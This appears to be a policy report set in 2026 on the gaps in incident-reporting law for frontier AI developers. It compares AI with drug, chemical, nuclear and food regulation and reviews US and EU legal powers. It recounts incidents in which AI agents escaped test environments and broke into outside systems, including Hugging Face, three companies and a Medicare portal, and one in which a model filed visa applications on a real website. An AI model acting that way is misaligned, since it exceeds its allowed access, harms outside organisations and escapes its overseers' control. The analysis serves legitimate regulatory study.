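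Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test, and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that lawyers were disputing how far it applies. The Commission still seems to be preparing to go further. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission could open formal investigations of both companies that month, although the decision might be delayed until January.

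The Commission has said publicly only that it is "currently assessing the replies" from the two companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It has asked whether the breaches affected any EU-based organisations. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

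Under that theory, the Commission could fine a company for poor risk assessment without deciding whether a breach of this kind is a serious incident or whether OpenAI or Anthropic reported too late. It would still have to address the research exclusion, so a formal case might show how far the Act covers models in testing.

### What the nearest equivalents would have triggered

The older industries have no exact equivalent of an agent that leaves its test environment and enters someone else's computer, so the table pairs each AI incident with the closest event in a drug trial, chemical plant or reactor.

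| AI incident | Nearest equivalent | What the rules would require | Where the analogy breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents take over OpenAI's internal server on July 5 | Reactor staff find a fault that could have stopped equipment from containing radioactive material | A call to the NRC within 8 hours and a written report within 60 days | The NRC approves a reactor's operating limits in advance, while OpenAI chose its own |
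| Agents breach Hugging Face | Chlorine drifts from a chemical plant onto a neighbour's land and injures nobody | An immediate call to emergency officials if at least 10 pounds escaped within 24 hours, then a written follow-up | A plant can weigh chlorine, but there is no agreed measure of an intrusion |
| The test reveals that OpenAI's research model will attack outsiders | An animal study suggests that an experimental drug poses a significant risk to people | A report to the FDA and the trial's investigators within 15 days of the sponsor's determination | A drug is the same substance in every laboratory, while a model may behave differently with other tools or safeguards |
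| Gemini breaks into three companies during an outside test | A participant at an outside hospital has a serious, unexpected reaction to a trial drug | An immediate report from the investigator to the sponsor, then one to the FDA within 15 days, or 7 if the reaction is life-threatening | The participant agreed to take part and suffered a physical injury, neither of which was true of the three companies |
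| An agent breaches the Medicare portal | Gas from a chemical plant reaches a government building | An immediate call to state and local officials if enough gas escaped | Gas usually stays near the plant, while an agent can reach a government on another continent |
| A model files visa applications on a real website | A test accidentally shuts down a running reactor | A call to the NRC within 4 hours and a written report within 60 days | Instruments show a shutdown at once, but an incomplete form can look like an applicant's mistake |
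| A false tip goes unnoticed for two months | Reactor staff discover that a backup system was out of action for longer than its limits allowed | A written report within 60 days of discovery | The tip disabled no safety equipment, and its main risks were wasted police time and suspicion of an innocent person |

Most of these equivalents would require a report even though nobody had been hurt. But the table makes the older industries' rules look slightly stricter than they are, because it uses the most suitable rule from each. A chemical plant that had the equivalent of OpenAI's July 5 discovery could keep its investigation on file and submit it only if the EPA asked. A drug sponsor reports harm to patients, so a computer intrusion at an outside company would not trigger a safety report. Only the nuclear rules would reliably produce reports of failed safeguards before anything escaped.

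Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told KQED in July that the breach resembled an outbreak of illness that investigators had tentatively linked to the lettuce grower Taylor Farms. The grower stopped selling its lettuce while the FDA investigated, but Calvin said OpenAI could not promise that its agents wouldn't do the same thing again. OpenAI did shut down the research model completely on July 25. The FDA can order a recall if a food company refuses to withdraw a dangerous product, but California's emergency office has no comparable power over a model.

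## Why no federal agency can readily demand reports

The NRC learns of reactor shutdowns because Congress gave it authority over reactors, and the FDA learns of deaths in drug trials because Congress gave it authority over drugs. Congress has given no agency similar authority over AI models. As an argument, this first explanation for the gap runs as follows:

1. A federal agency may demand only the reports that Congress has authorised.
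2. Existing authorisations cover particular things, such as foods, drugs, chemical substances and nuclear materials.
3. Training or running a general-purpose AI model is none of these.
4. So no agency has a standing power to require reports from frontier AI developers.

Agencies do need authority from Congress, and they take the limit seriously, as the FDA long did with notices about food ingredients.

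General-purpose models fall outside the regulated categories, although some uses of AI fall inside them. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies with driverless cars to report crashes, because its authority covers motor vehicles and the systems that steer them. A 2022 law directs CISA to write rules requiring companies that run critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks on their own systems. Neither power covers a developer whose agent breaks into someone else's servers.

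Several statutes let the government ask almost any company for information, so the argument is weaker where it assumes that every reporting power is tied to a product. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memo from the Institute for Law and AI that predates most of the events below, examines eleven groups of powers. It concludes that they could not support full federal oversight of AI, by which it means tracking and licensing chips, training and release. A duty to report would be much less ambitious.

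| Power | What it could support | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | Regular reports on training, security and test results | Commerce has mostly used it for one-off surveys of an industry |
| Federal Trade Commission Act, section 6(b) | Answers to detailed questions, without any suspicion of wrongdoing | Designed for studies, with small fines for silence |
| Federal Trade Commission Act, section 5 | Audits and reports that a company accepts in a settlement | Reaches only companies accused of unfair or deceptive conduct |
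| Export controls | Information that a company supplies to get a licence | Needs an export or a foreign user |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Reports on foreign customers who rent computing power | Needs a declared emergency and a foreign party |
| Federal contracts | Any report that the contract specifies | A company can turn down the contract |

Contracts are the simplest of these. The president can set terms for federal purchases if they are reasonably connected to economy and efficiency, a test that courts apply leniently. Federal contracts for refrigerators already require suppliers to track and report chemicals that damage the ozone layer, so a clause requiring reports of AI incidents would have some precedent.

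However, a developer could avoid the clause by giving up federal business, and the government can't freely punish a company for refusing its terms. In February 2026 the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to the Brennan Center, a federal judge found the label an unconstitutional abuse of executive power.

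### The Federal Trade Commission's power to ask questions

Section 6(b) lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order companies to file "annual or special" reports about their business. In January 2024 the FTC sent such orders to OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent company to study their partnerships. In September 2025 it sent more orders to seven companies whose chatbots act as companions.

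The statute allows annual reports, so the FTC may not be limited to a single study. In the 1970s it required about 450 large manufacturers to file yearly figures for each line of business, and a federal appeals court upheld the programme in 1978. The FTC could therefore probably require frontier developers to report their safety incidents every year.

A requirement to report events within 24 hours would be harder to base on Section 6(b), because the FTC would have to order companies to report events that had not happened yet, which goes well beyond its usual practice. The fine for not filing is also only several hundred dollars a day, although the FTC can ask a court to order compliance.

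The FTC enforces Section 5, which bans unfair and deceptive practices, case by case. If a developer publicly promised to disclose incidents and then hid one, the FTC could call that deceptive. The agency built up its data-security practice under Section 5 through lawsuits, most of which ended in settlements that required safeguards and outside audits. According to the institute's memo, there was little sign that the FTC wanted a similar role in AI safety, and a consumer-protection law fits poorly with risks such as weapons development.

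### Export controls: a strong power that produces few reports

The Commerce Department has shown how much pressure it can put on an AI developer without a new statute. On June 12, 2026, it sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for something the published rules allow. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, use its Fable and Mythos models. The company said it couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone.

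The government imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after hearing that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards against hacking. It exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos restriction on June 26 and lifted all the restrictions on June 30, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). S&P Global (2026) reported that the official in charge of export controls later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and were not required to.

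Commerce relied on two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. One is a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The law firm considers the way Commerce used them unprecedented for several reasons:

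- Commerce had never before treated a model itself as a controlled technology, as distinct from its weights or source code.
- It treated use of a model over the internet as an export, although it had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not one.
- It applied a rule about particular countries to every foreign person in the world.

A bill in Congress would authorise the Commerce Department to control remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think the department lacks that power now. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada has sued, arguing that the letter exceeded the department's authority.

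The letter required a licence but created no duty to report. Commerce could still obtain reports indirectly, by asking about past incidents in a licence application or by granting a licence on condition that the company report new ones. But other developers would have no duty to report until they received letters of their own, and Commerce doesn't publish such letters, so companies would have no common definition of a reportable event. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) argues that Commerce may be limited to one-off private directives unless the government accepts broader safety rules for AI.

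### The 2023 order and the rule that Commerce never finished

The federal government has required safety reports from frontier developers once before, under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. The order directed the Commerce Department to collect the reports under the Defense Production Act. Congress passed that law during the Korean War to steer industry towards national defence and has since extended it to many other emergencies. Section 705 lets the president require any person to submit reports that he considers necessary or appropriate to administer the Act.

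The order set three initial thresholds, which Commerce could change:

- a model trained with more than 10^26 operations
- a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, with more than 10^23 operations
- a cluster of computers in one data centre that could perform 10^20 operations a second, with connections faster than 100 gigabits a second

A cluster at the limit, running at full speed, would need just under 12 days to perform 10^26 operations. Commerce would therefore have known about most of the machines that could train a frontier model in a few months, whether or not anyone was using them for that.

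Developers had to report their training plans, who held the models' weights, how they protected training and weights from theft, and the results of red-teaming (tests in which people try to make a model do harm). Commerce said publicly that it was requiring reports by January 29, 2024, though it had not yet proposed a rule.

The Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule in September 2024. Every quarter, a company would have told Commerce whether it was training a model with more than 10^26 operations, had a large enough computing cluster, or planned to do either within six months. Commerce would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. Commerce expected no more than 15 companies to qualify. Deliberately ignoring a demand under Section 705 of the Defense Production Act is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison.

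The proposed duty had all five parts, but it required periodic reports and set no deadline tied to an incident. If the rule had been in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI's quarterly notice covering that month would have been due on October 15. If Commerce had asked about break-ins that day, OpenAI could have answered as late as November 14, four months after the breach. The notice covering May and June, when the agents first reached the internet, would have been due on July 15, two days after the breach ended.

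The rule would have been more useful before a model's release, because the Commerce Department would have known who was training a frontier model, how well the company protected it and the results of its tests. No federal agency now has a right to that information.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. Three days later he told agencies to review what they had done under it and suspend or reverse anything that conflicted with his AI policy. Commerce never issued a final rule.

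Nobody sued over the reports while the order was in force, so no court decided whether the Defense Production Act authorized the government to require them. Critics objected that the Act was about production, not restriction, and that AI was not a national emergency. The institute's memo calls these arguments "legally dubious", and Section 705 supports that view because it expressly mentions reports.

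A better objection is that Commerce has mostly used Section 705 for one-time surveys of an industry, while the 2023 order demanded reports indefinitely and in peacetime. Before that order, Commerce had last surveyed AI in 1994. President George H. W. Bush had complained in 1992 that peacetime surveys under Section 705 would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of people in business. Most of the Act is also temporary, and the 2019 renewal ran to September 2025. Section 705 lets the president keep collecting information for two years after the Act lapses, but a permanent reporting system would require Congress to keep renewing the Act.

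Trump's revocation removed the order but left Section 705 unchanged. A president could order Commerce to collect these reports again and would have a fair chance of winning if challenged in court. A lack of legal authority therefore explains why no agency receives such reports automatically, but not why the executive branch stopped asking for them.

### Loper Bright and the Paperwork Reduction Act

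The Supreme Court has made it riskier for agencies to stretch an old statute to cover AI. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) concerned a federal agency that made herring boats pay for the observers who monitored their catch. The statute let the agency require observers but didn't clearly say who had to pay for them. Since *Chevron* (1984), courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, so judges now decide for themselves what a statute means.

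Courts would give the executive more leeway under some of the powers it might use to demand reports than under others. When Congress has clearly left a decision to the executive, courts must respect that choice within its limits. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act leaves such a decision to the president by letting him demand what he thinks appropriate "in his discretion". But a judge would still decide independently whether an open-ended series of AI safety reports helps to administer the Act.

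Commerce's position on remote access looks more vulnerable. The Court said an agency's reading of a statute carries more weight if the agency has been consistent, and Commerce's letter to Anthropic contradicts three of its opinions. However, Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most ordinary court review, so a challenger has to show that Commerce acted entirely outside its powers.

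Even an agency with clear authority has to follow the Paperwork Reduction Act. Before asking ten or more people or companies the same questions, it must publish its plan, take comments for 60 days, allow another 30 days for comments to the White House budget office, and get that office's approval. An agency can't penalise anyone for ignoring a request that lacks this approval.

There may be fewer than ten frontier AI developers in the United States, but the budget office's regulations treat any rule of general application as reaching at least ten. The FTC often stays below ten by sending its Section 6(b) orders to nine companies or fewer. The Paperwork Reduction Act usually delays a permanent reporting system by months. However, the budget office can approve an urgent request much faster, so the Act can't explain why the country still has no system three years after the 2023 order.

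### Voluntary testing, an accord and a directive

At the start of 2026, the Trump administration presented cooperation with AI developers as voluntary. By October it was calling incident reports mandatory, although it had gained no new legal power in the meantime.

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which told agencies to design a voluntary framework for testing "covered frontier models". The NSA decides which models qualify by measuring their hacking abilities in classified tests, which avoids the weaknesses of counting operations. A developer may then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

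The FDA has the same 30 days to study an application for a drug trial, but it can block the trial. The order states that nothing in its section on testing authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It also doesn't require developers to report incidents. If a company takes part, officials can examine the model themselves, which is more useful than a written report, but a company that declines doesn't have to give them any information.

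In late September, after a series of incidents, the heads of several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for advanced AI.) Under the accord, companies should have rigorous internal controls and should quickly detect and fix problems (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). Stan reported that Trump has called the accord "morally binding", which suggests that it is not legally binding.

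Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Five days later, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the task force directed developers to disclose incidents immediately. In *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, Gold (2026) described the directive as a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

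*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the full text of the directive. The directive calls reporting "not optional" and "a critical national security obligation", but it doesn't cite a statute or regulation or name a penalty. The only agreement it mentions is "a memorandum of understanding" with the leading developers, presumably the September accord. Otherwise, it relies on the government's general responsibility to protect its systems and the public.

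The administration's later actions also suggest that the October directive had no legal force of its own. At its first formal meeting, on October 15, the task force discussed no new laws or rules, according to Stan. The next day, NIST, NSA and CISA defined a control incident in voluntary guidance. By mid-November the task force was urging agencies to limit the liability of companies that report voluntarily, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. The task force would have had less need for this incentive if the directive had created an enforceable duty to report.

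A developer might still be unwise to ignore it. Emil Michael, who is building the reporting channel, has vowed to use export controls and other executive powers against companies that don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. That threat is believable because in June a single letter led Anthropic to withdraw two models from every customer.

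Such a threat is less predictable than a legal duty. Under a statute, a company can look up what it must report, the deadline and the maximum fine, and it can defend itself in court. Officials acting under the directive could punish one developer severely for failing to report and overlook the same failure by another. A company that can't predict the consequences of a report may disclose only what outsiders are likely to discover anyway.

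On December 3 the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on how prosecutors will judge the internal controls of companies that develop or use advanced AI. Smalley reports that the department said it would not act as a "general regulator" of AI. The guidance gives companies a reason to detect problems early and fix them, since doing so could help if prosecutors later investigate. It does not require companies to report incidents to the government.

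### What securities law makes AI companies disclose

Federal securities law does require some AI developers to disclose information, but Congress wrote it to protect investors. A company that wants to sell shares to the public must first file a registration statement, usually Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The statement must include material facts, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important.

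Anthropic filed an S-1 in October 2026. In a November 10 amendment, it disclosed that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, the point at which AI substantially speeds up the development of more capable AI. The policy applies whether the company has observed the acceleration or only expects it. Anthropic said it based its decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

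A safety regulator would want to know this, because if AI research is about to speed up, officials will have less time to respond to each new model. Anthropic published the information, although no federal AI law required it to.

The disclosure regime has all five parts of a reporting duty:

| Part | Under securities law |
|---|---|
| Who must report | Companies that offer shares to the public or already have publicly traded shares |
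| Trigger | A planned sale of shares, the end of each quarter and year, and certain major events |
| Deadline | Before the sale, then on a fixed schedule, with four business days for most major events |
| Recipient | The SEC and the public |
| Penalty | Lawsuits by the SEC and by investors who lost money, and prison for deliberate fraud |

The penalty is much stronger than any in the state AI laws. If a registration statement is materially misleading, investors who bought the shares can recover their losses from the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. For a company selling billions of dollars in shares, the damages could be far larger than California's $1 million fine.

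Materiality is a poor test of danger, however. The same accident may be material for a small developer but not for a very large one. Google's revenue is so large that break-ins by Gemini at three other companies might not matter to its shareholders, even if engineers and officials could learn a lot from them. A developer that stays private doesn't have to make such filings at all.

Another gap in the SEC's rule on cybersecurity incidents is that it covers only harm to a listed company's own systems and information. The company must report such an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. If OpenAI and Hugging Face had both been listed in July 2026, Hugging Face, as the victim, might have had to file a report within days. OpenAI would probably have had to mention the breach only in a later quarterly or annual report, and only if lawsuits, lost customers or government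 action had made it important to investors.

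## Whether reporting laws wait for disasters

In 2023 President Biden used a Korean War-era law to require reports from AI developers, so a lack of legal authority can't fully explain why they have fewer reporting duties than companies in the other industries. Another possible explanation is that legislatures require companies to report only after visible mass harm. AI has caused no mass deaths that people plainly attribute to it, so on this view legislatures have not yet imposed similar duties on its developers.

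The history of the four older industries seems to support this, since a disaster or a scare preceded many of their main reporting duties.

| Event | Harm | Reporting duty that followed | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, October 1937 | More than 100 deaths | Companies must submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug (June 1938) | 8 months |
| Thalidomide, linked to birth defects in November 1961 | More than 10,000 babies with birth defects, nearly all outside the US | Companies must report animal tests before human trials, and patients' reactions after approval (October 1962) | 11 months |
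| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | No deaths or injuries | Reactor operators must phone the NRC about serious events within an hour (February 1980) | 11 months |
| Bhopal, December 1984 | More than 3,800 deaths in India | Chemical plants must report dangerous releases immediately and routine emissions every year (October 1986) | 22 months |
| Contaminated spinach, peanut butter and pet food, 2006 to 2007 | At least three deaths, about 800 illnesses and many dead pets | Food companies must report dangerous food within 24 hours (September 2007) | 6 months from the first pet food recalls |

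In most of these cases, somebody had already been pushing for a law for years, and the disaster changed what the law contained or when it passed.

### Two drug disasters

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company made a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new drug for infections, by dissolving it in diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze. The company tested the mixture only for flavour, appearance and fragrance. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that the product killed more than 100 people in 15 states. Selling it was not illegal in itself. The FDA could seize it only because it was called an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not.

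The company had no duty to report the deaths either. The FDA heard about them from a New York doctor on October 14, three days after physicians in Tulsa had alerted the American Medical Association. When inspectors reached the company, it already knew the drug was poisonous. It had sent telegrams to more than 1,000 salesmen, druggists and doctors asking them to return it, without telling them it could kill.

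The 1938 act required a company to file evidence of a new drug's safety with the FDA, and allowed it to start selling the drug 60 days later if the FDA did not object. The company still did not have to tell the FDA if patients died after taking the drug.

Congress had been working on the bill since June 1933. Cavers, who had helped draft the first version, writes in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that there was seldom any doubt that some law would pass. The long delay came from disputes over how strong it should be, including which agency would police advertising and how far courts could review official limits on insecticide residues on apples. None of the earlier versions required approval before sale, so Cavers thought the deaths might well have happened even if Congress had passed one of them. He attributes the new-drug provision directly to the disaster. The FDA credits the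 public outcry with getting the whole bill through Congress.

Thalidomide was a sedative that doctors in dozens of countries recommended for morning sickness. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, refused to approve it without better evidence of safety. But the drug's American distributor had already sent more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors for trials that the government did not regulate. Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports that about 20,000 patients took the drug, at least 207 of them while pregnant, and that 17 later reported having babies with deformities.

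Senator Estes Kefauver had been calling for stricter drug laws for two years by then, but few people in Congress listened, Clarke notes in *50 Years Ago*. Congress finally passed the *Drug Amendments of 1962*, which created the legal basis for many of the drug reports the government receives today. The law also let the government withdraw approval from a company that repeatedly or deliberately failed to file them.

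A law passed after a disaster might not have prevented it. The Cato Institute quotes two drug researchers who argue that the 1962 rules would still have let thalidomide onto the American market. The duty to report patients' reactions might have limited the damage, but it came 25 years after a company had kept quiet about a lethal drug.

### Bhopal and the food registry

The gas leak at Bhopal killed more than 3,800 people according to *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath*, while *A comparative assessment of major international disasters* cites estimates of up to 10,000 deaths in the first few days alone. The gas escaped from a plant run by an Indian subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American company. In August 1985, another Union Carbide plant, in Institute, West Virginia, leaked a toxic chemical, and more than 150 people needed medical attention. Wolf (1996), in *Fear and Loathing about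 the Public Right to Know*, reports that company officials had not notified the local authorities because they expected the gas to stay on the site.

Campaigners had already won many state and local laws on access to information about chemical hazards. Congress was also renewing Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up toxic waste, so supporters of a national law could attach it to that bill. Even so, a year after Bhopal, the House adopted the duty to report routine emissions by only 212 votes to 211, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The House*. John Dingell, a Democrat who opposed it, predicted that it would cover even the neighbourhood hairdresser. In July 1988 more than 19,000 manufacturing plants filed the first reports, according to the EPA's *History of the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) Program*.

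The food registry became law in a similar way. In 2006 E. coli in bagged spinach killed at least three people. Salmonella in peanut butter then made more than 600 people ill, and in March 2007 companies began recalling pet food that contained melamine, an industrial chemical. The fees that drug companies pay towards the FDA's reviews were due to expire that September, so Congress had to pass an FDA bill anyway, and it added the registry to that bill.

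### Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania suggests that reporting duties can arise without mass harm. A reactor partially melted down, but the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* reports no detectable health effects. About 140,000 people left their homes for a few days, and the accident dominated the news. The NRC's *Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident* says the accident had the greatest impact ever on nuclear regulation, with changes that included resident inspectors and immediate notice of serious events. In 1983 the NRC added the modern written event report, then due within 30 days, according to MacKinnon and Sandin in *Event Reporting Guidelines*.

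The NRC could do this because it already had authority over reactors and needed only the votes of its own commissioners. Supporters of chemical reporting needed a majority in the House, which they won by a single vote. If AI had a regulator with similar powers, an incident that hurt nobody might be enough to prompt a reporting rule.

The accident also followed a near miss. In September 1977 the same type of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there made the same mistake of cutting back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage. The NRC and the reactor's manufacturer knew about the event, but nobody made sure the operators at Three Mile Island learned from it. The NRC tightened its rules only after the accident 18 months later.

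### What research on disasters has found

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, rare and harmful event that draws attention to a problem. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most changed which issues dominated debate in their field. Afterwards, interest groups often tried to widen the issue or contain it. An event's effect depended partly on which groups were already active in the field.

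The attention a disaster gets depends partly on deaths and damage. MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides on Birkland's book *After Disaster* also list media coverage, the disaster's scope, how many people speak up about it and their attitudes to existing policy. This model fits earthquakes better than hurricanes, because there is more politics around earthquakes. Attention is only a first step toward a law, since a legislature can debate an issue for months and pass nothing.

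In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), Carpenter and Sin use the 1938 drug act to test what they call the "tragedy narrative", in which a dramatic event angers the public and politicians respond with regulation. In his later history of the FDA, *Reputation and Power* (2010), Carpenter argues that catastrophe was not the main cause of either drug law. He mainly credits the FDA and its allies in Congress, who shaped how the public understood each crisis.

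A former FDA employee summarises the evidence in a review of the book for Asterisk. The Elixir deaths received limited news coverage at first. Public sympathy grew after a report, written with help from the Department of Agriculture, drew attention to the death of a young white girl. In 1962, while the drug bill was foundering, Kefauver's staff leaked to *The Washington Post* the story of Kelsey's refusal. The article appeared in July, and Congress had passed the bill by October.

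Carpenter may understate how much the deaths mattered, since without them the FDA would have had no story to tell. But the FDA had wanted more power well before 1937 and got it only when there was both a disaster and a bill in Congress.

Any list like the table above also has a selection problem. It is compiled by taking existing laws and looking for a disaster that came before each one, and disasters are common enough that such a search will usually find one. A fairer test would start with disasters and count how many led to a reporting duty.

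### Duties that came before any accident

Congress controlled civilian nuclear power before it existed. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the government the owner of all fissile material, the fuel for both bombs and reactors. A second act in 1954 let licensed companies run reactors and authorised the NRC's predecessor to require records and reports from them. The first full-scale American civilian plant started up three years later.

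Legislators had already seen what nuclear energy could do at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but those deaths came from a weapon that worked as intended, not from an industrial accident. The more important difference from other industries was ownership. The government had paid for the technology, treated it as a military secret and owned the fuel until 1964, so companies had to accept its terms to enter the industry. Frontier AI developers built their models with mostly private money and own them, so a government that wants reports has to impose the duty on companies that are already operating.

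The EU's AI Act is a more direct counterexample. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024 without an AI disaster to prompt it. A scandal in the Netherlands probably helped. The Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of benefits fraud, partly by using a risk-scoring algorithm, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. But that algorithm was nothing like a frontier model. Lawmakers worked out most of the rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so a popular product that hadn't caused large-scale harm seems to have focused their attention.

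California, New York and Illinois also enacted their laws before OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems, Illinois by only five days. But California's legislators narrowed the reporting trigger in response to the bill's opponents, and a recent disaster might have made that concession harder to defend. This suggests that legislatures can pass a reporting law without a disaster, but may have to accept a weaker one.

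### What the near misses of 2026 have produced

Governments responded quickly to the break-ins of 2026. The White House accord and the directive to disclose incidents followed within three months of the Hugging Face breach, and officials in California and the EU also began inquiries. But by early December none of this had created a new statutory duty.

It is too early to conclude that near misses cannot lead to legislation. Congress took eight months to act after the Elixir deaths and 22 months after Bhopal, and fewer than five months had passed since Hugging Face announced the breach. Several AI bills were also pending in Congress, as drug bills were in 1937 and 1962.

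Still, the AI case lacks two things that helped in the earlier cases. One is an agency with its own account of what happened. In 1937 the FDA assigned almost all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to finding the remaining elixir, and its commissioner used the episode to argue for a stronger law. After the Hugging Face breach, the most detailed accounts came from OpenAI itself and from outside researchers who had agreed with OpenAI on what they would examine.

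The other factor is a victim whom the public can picture. A mother wrote to President Roosevelt about her daughter's death from the elixir and begged him to stop such sales. By contrast, Hugging Face is a technology company that stopped the intrusion itself, and the State Department lost nothing when an Anthropic model filed incomplete visa applications. Legislators can explain why such incidents matter only by arguing from what a more capable agent might do next time.

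Voluntary action by companies could also reduce the pressure for a law. After Bhopal, the chemical industry's trade association said 90% of the firms it had recently surveyed had begun intensive safety audits, and the Los Angeles Times' *Concern for Safety* says the industry was hurrying to act before Congress or the states did. Congress passed the right-to-know act anyway, so the AI companies' accord with the White House may not delay legislation for long.

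### Harm that is hard to see

AI might also do great damage without any one memorable event, for example through many small frauds and break-ins. Past harms of this kind have seldom led to reporting duties by themselves. In 1937 the FDA's commissioner pointed out that dinitrophenol, a drug that had been on sale for years, was still causing deaths and blindness. By the EPA's count, more than 6,900 toxic releases killed 135 Americans over five years in the early 1980s. In both cases, Congress did not act until a larger disaster occurred.

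Slow harm can do more to prompt reporting laws if people can trace it to a product. Thalidomide injured babies over several years, but the malformations were rare and distinctive. When the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz first surveyed the parents of affected babies, about 20% of the mothers reported taking the drug. When he then asked about thalidomide by name, the figure rose to half. Most AI harms are not so distinctive. The victim of a computer break-in may not be able to tell whether the intruder was a person or an AI agent, let alone which company trained the agent.

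A sudden disaster can also lead to a law about slow harm. After the Bhopal gas leak, the House voted by a margin of one to require emissions reports covering routine pollution, which had little to do with such a leak. A serious AI accident could similarly give legislators a chance to require regular reports on fraud or on models' behaviour inside companies.

Individual deaths have already led to one narrow reporting duty in AI. After parents sued chatbot companies over their teenagers' suicides, California passed a law in 2025 on "companion" chatbots, which simulate a personal relationship. From July 2027, their operators must file annual reports with the state's Office of Suicide Prevention that include how often they referred users to crisis services. It is very hard to establish whether a chatbot caused a particular suicide, but legislators knew who the victims and their grieving families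 were and acted without waiting for proof.

Without reports, though, nobody can count the harm that might justify requiring them. Before 1962, American doctors did not have to record who received thalidomide or follow up with those patients, so the 17 known cases from the trials are probably an undercount. If AI developers don't have to look for break-ins by their agents or report them, legislators may likewise see a count that is much too low.

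## Whether a reportable AI event can be defined

Legislators who decided not to wait for a disaster would still have to write down what a company must report. The third explanation for the gap is that nobody can do this yet:

1. A reporting duty works only if a company can tell when a report is due.
2. Experts and governments have not agreed on which AI failures should make one due.
3. So a reporting duty for AI developers would not work yet.

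Good evidence supports the second premise. Wei and Heim found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. The Future Society (2026), a think tank, listed "inconsistent and unclear" definitions first among its findings from the 2025 Athens Roundtable, a meeting about preventing serious AI incidents.

People disagree about which models and which events a reporting duty should cover. A company also has to notice an event before it can report it, and a better definition does not help much with that.

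### Which models the duty covers

The state laws apply to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and the EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25. These thresholds stay fixed while developers learn to get the same ability from less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

The table starts with a model that takes 5 × 10^26 operations today, five times the states' threshold. It shows how many operations an equally able model would need later, at the estimated rate and at a slower one.

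| Time | If the need falls sixfold a year | If it falls threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 |
| After 1 year | 8.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| After 2 years | 1.4 × 10^25 | 5.6 × 10^25 |
| After 3 years | 2.3 × 10^24 | 1.9 × 10^25 |

A developer could match the model without crossing the states' threshold after about 11 months at the faster rate, or about 18 months at the slower one. Developers also use some of these savings to build more capable models, so the largest models may stay above the threshold for longer.

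Some leading models are already below the threshold of 10^26 operations. Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) states that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer operations than that to train. It adds that public estimates of Anthropic's training computation have usually been too high, so outsiders can't reliably tell which models the laws cover.

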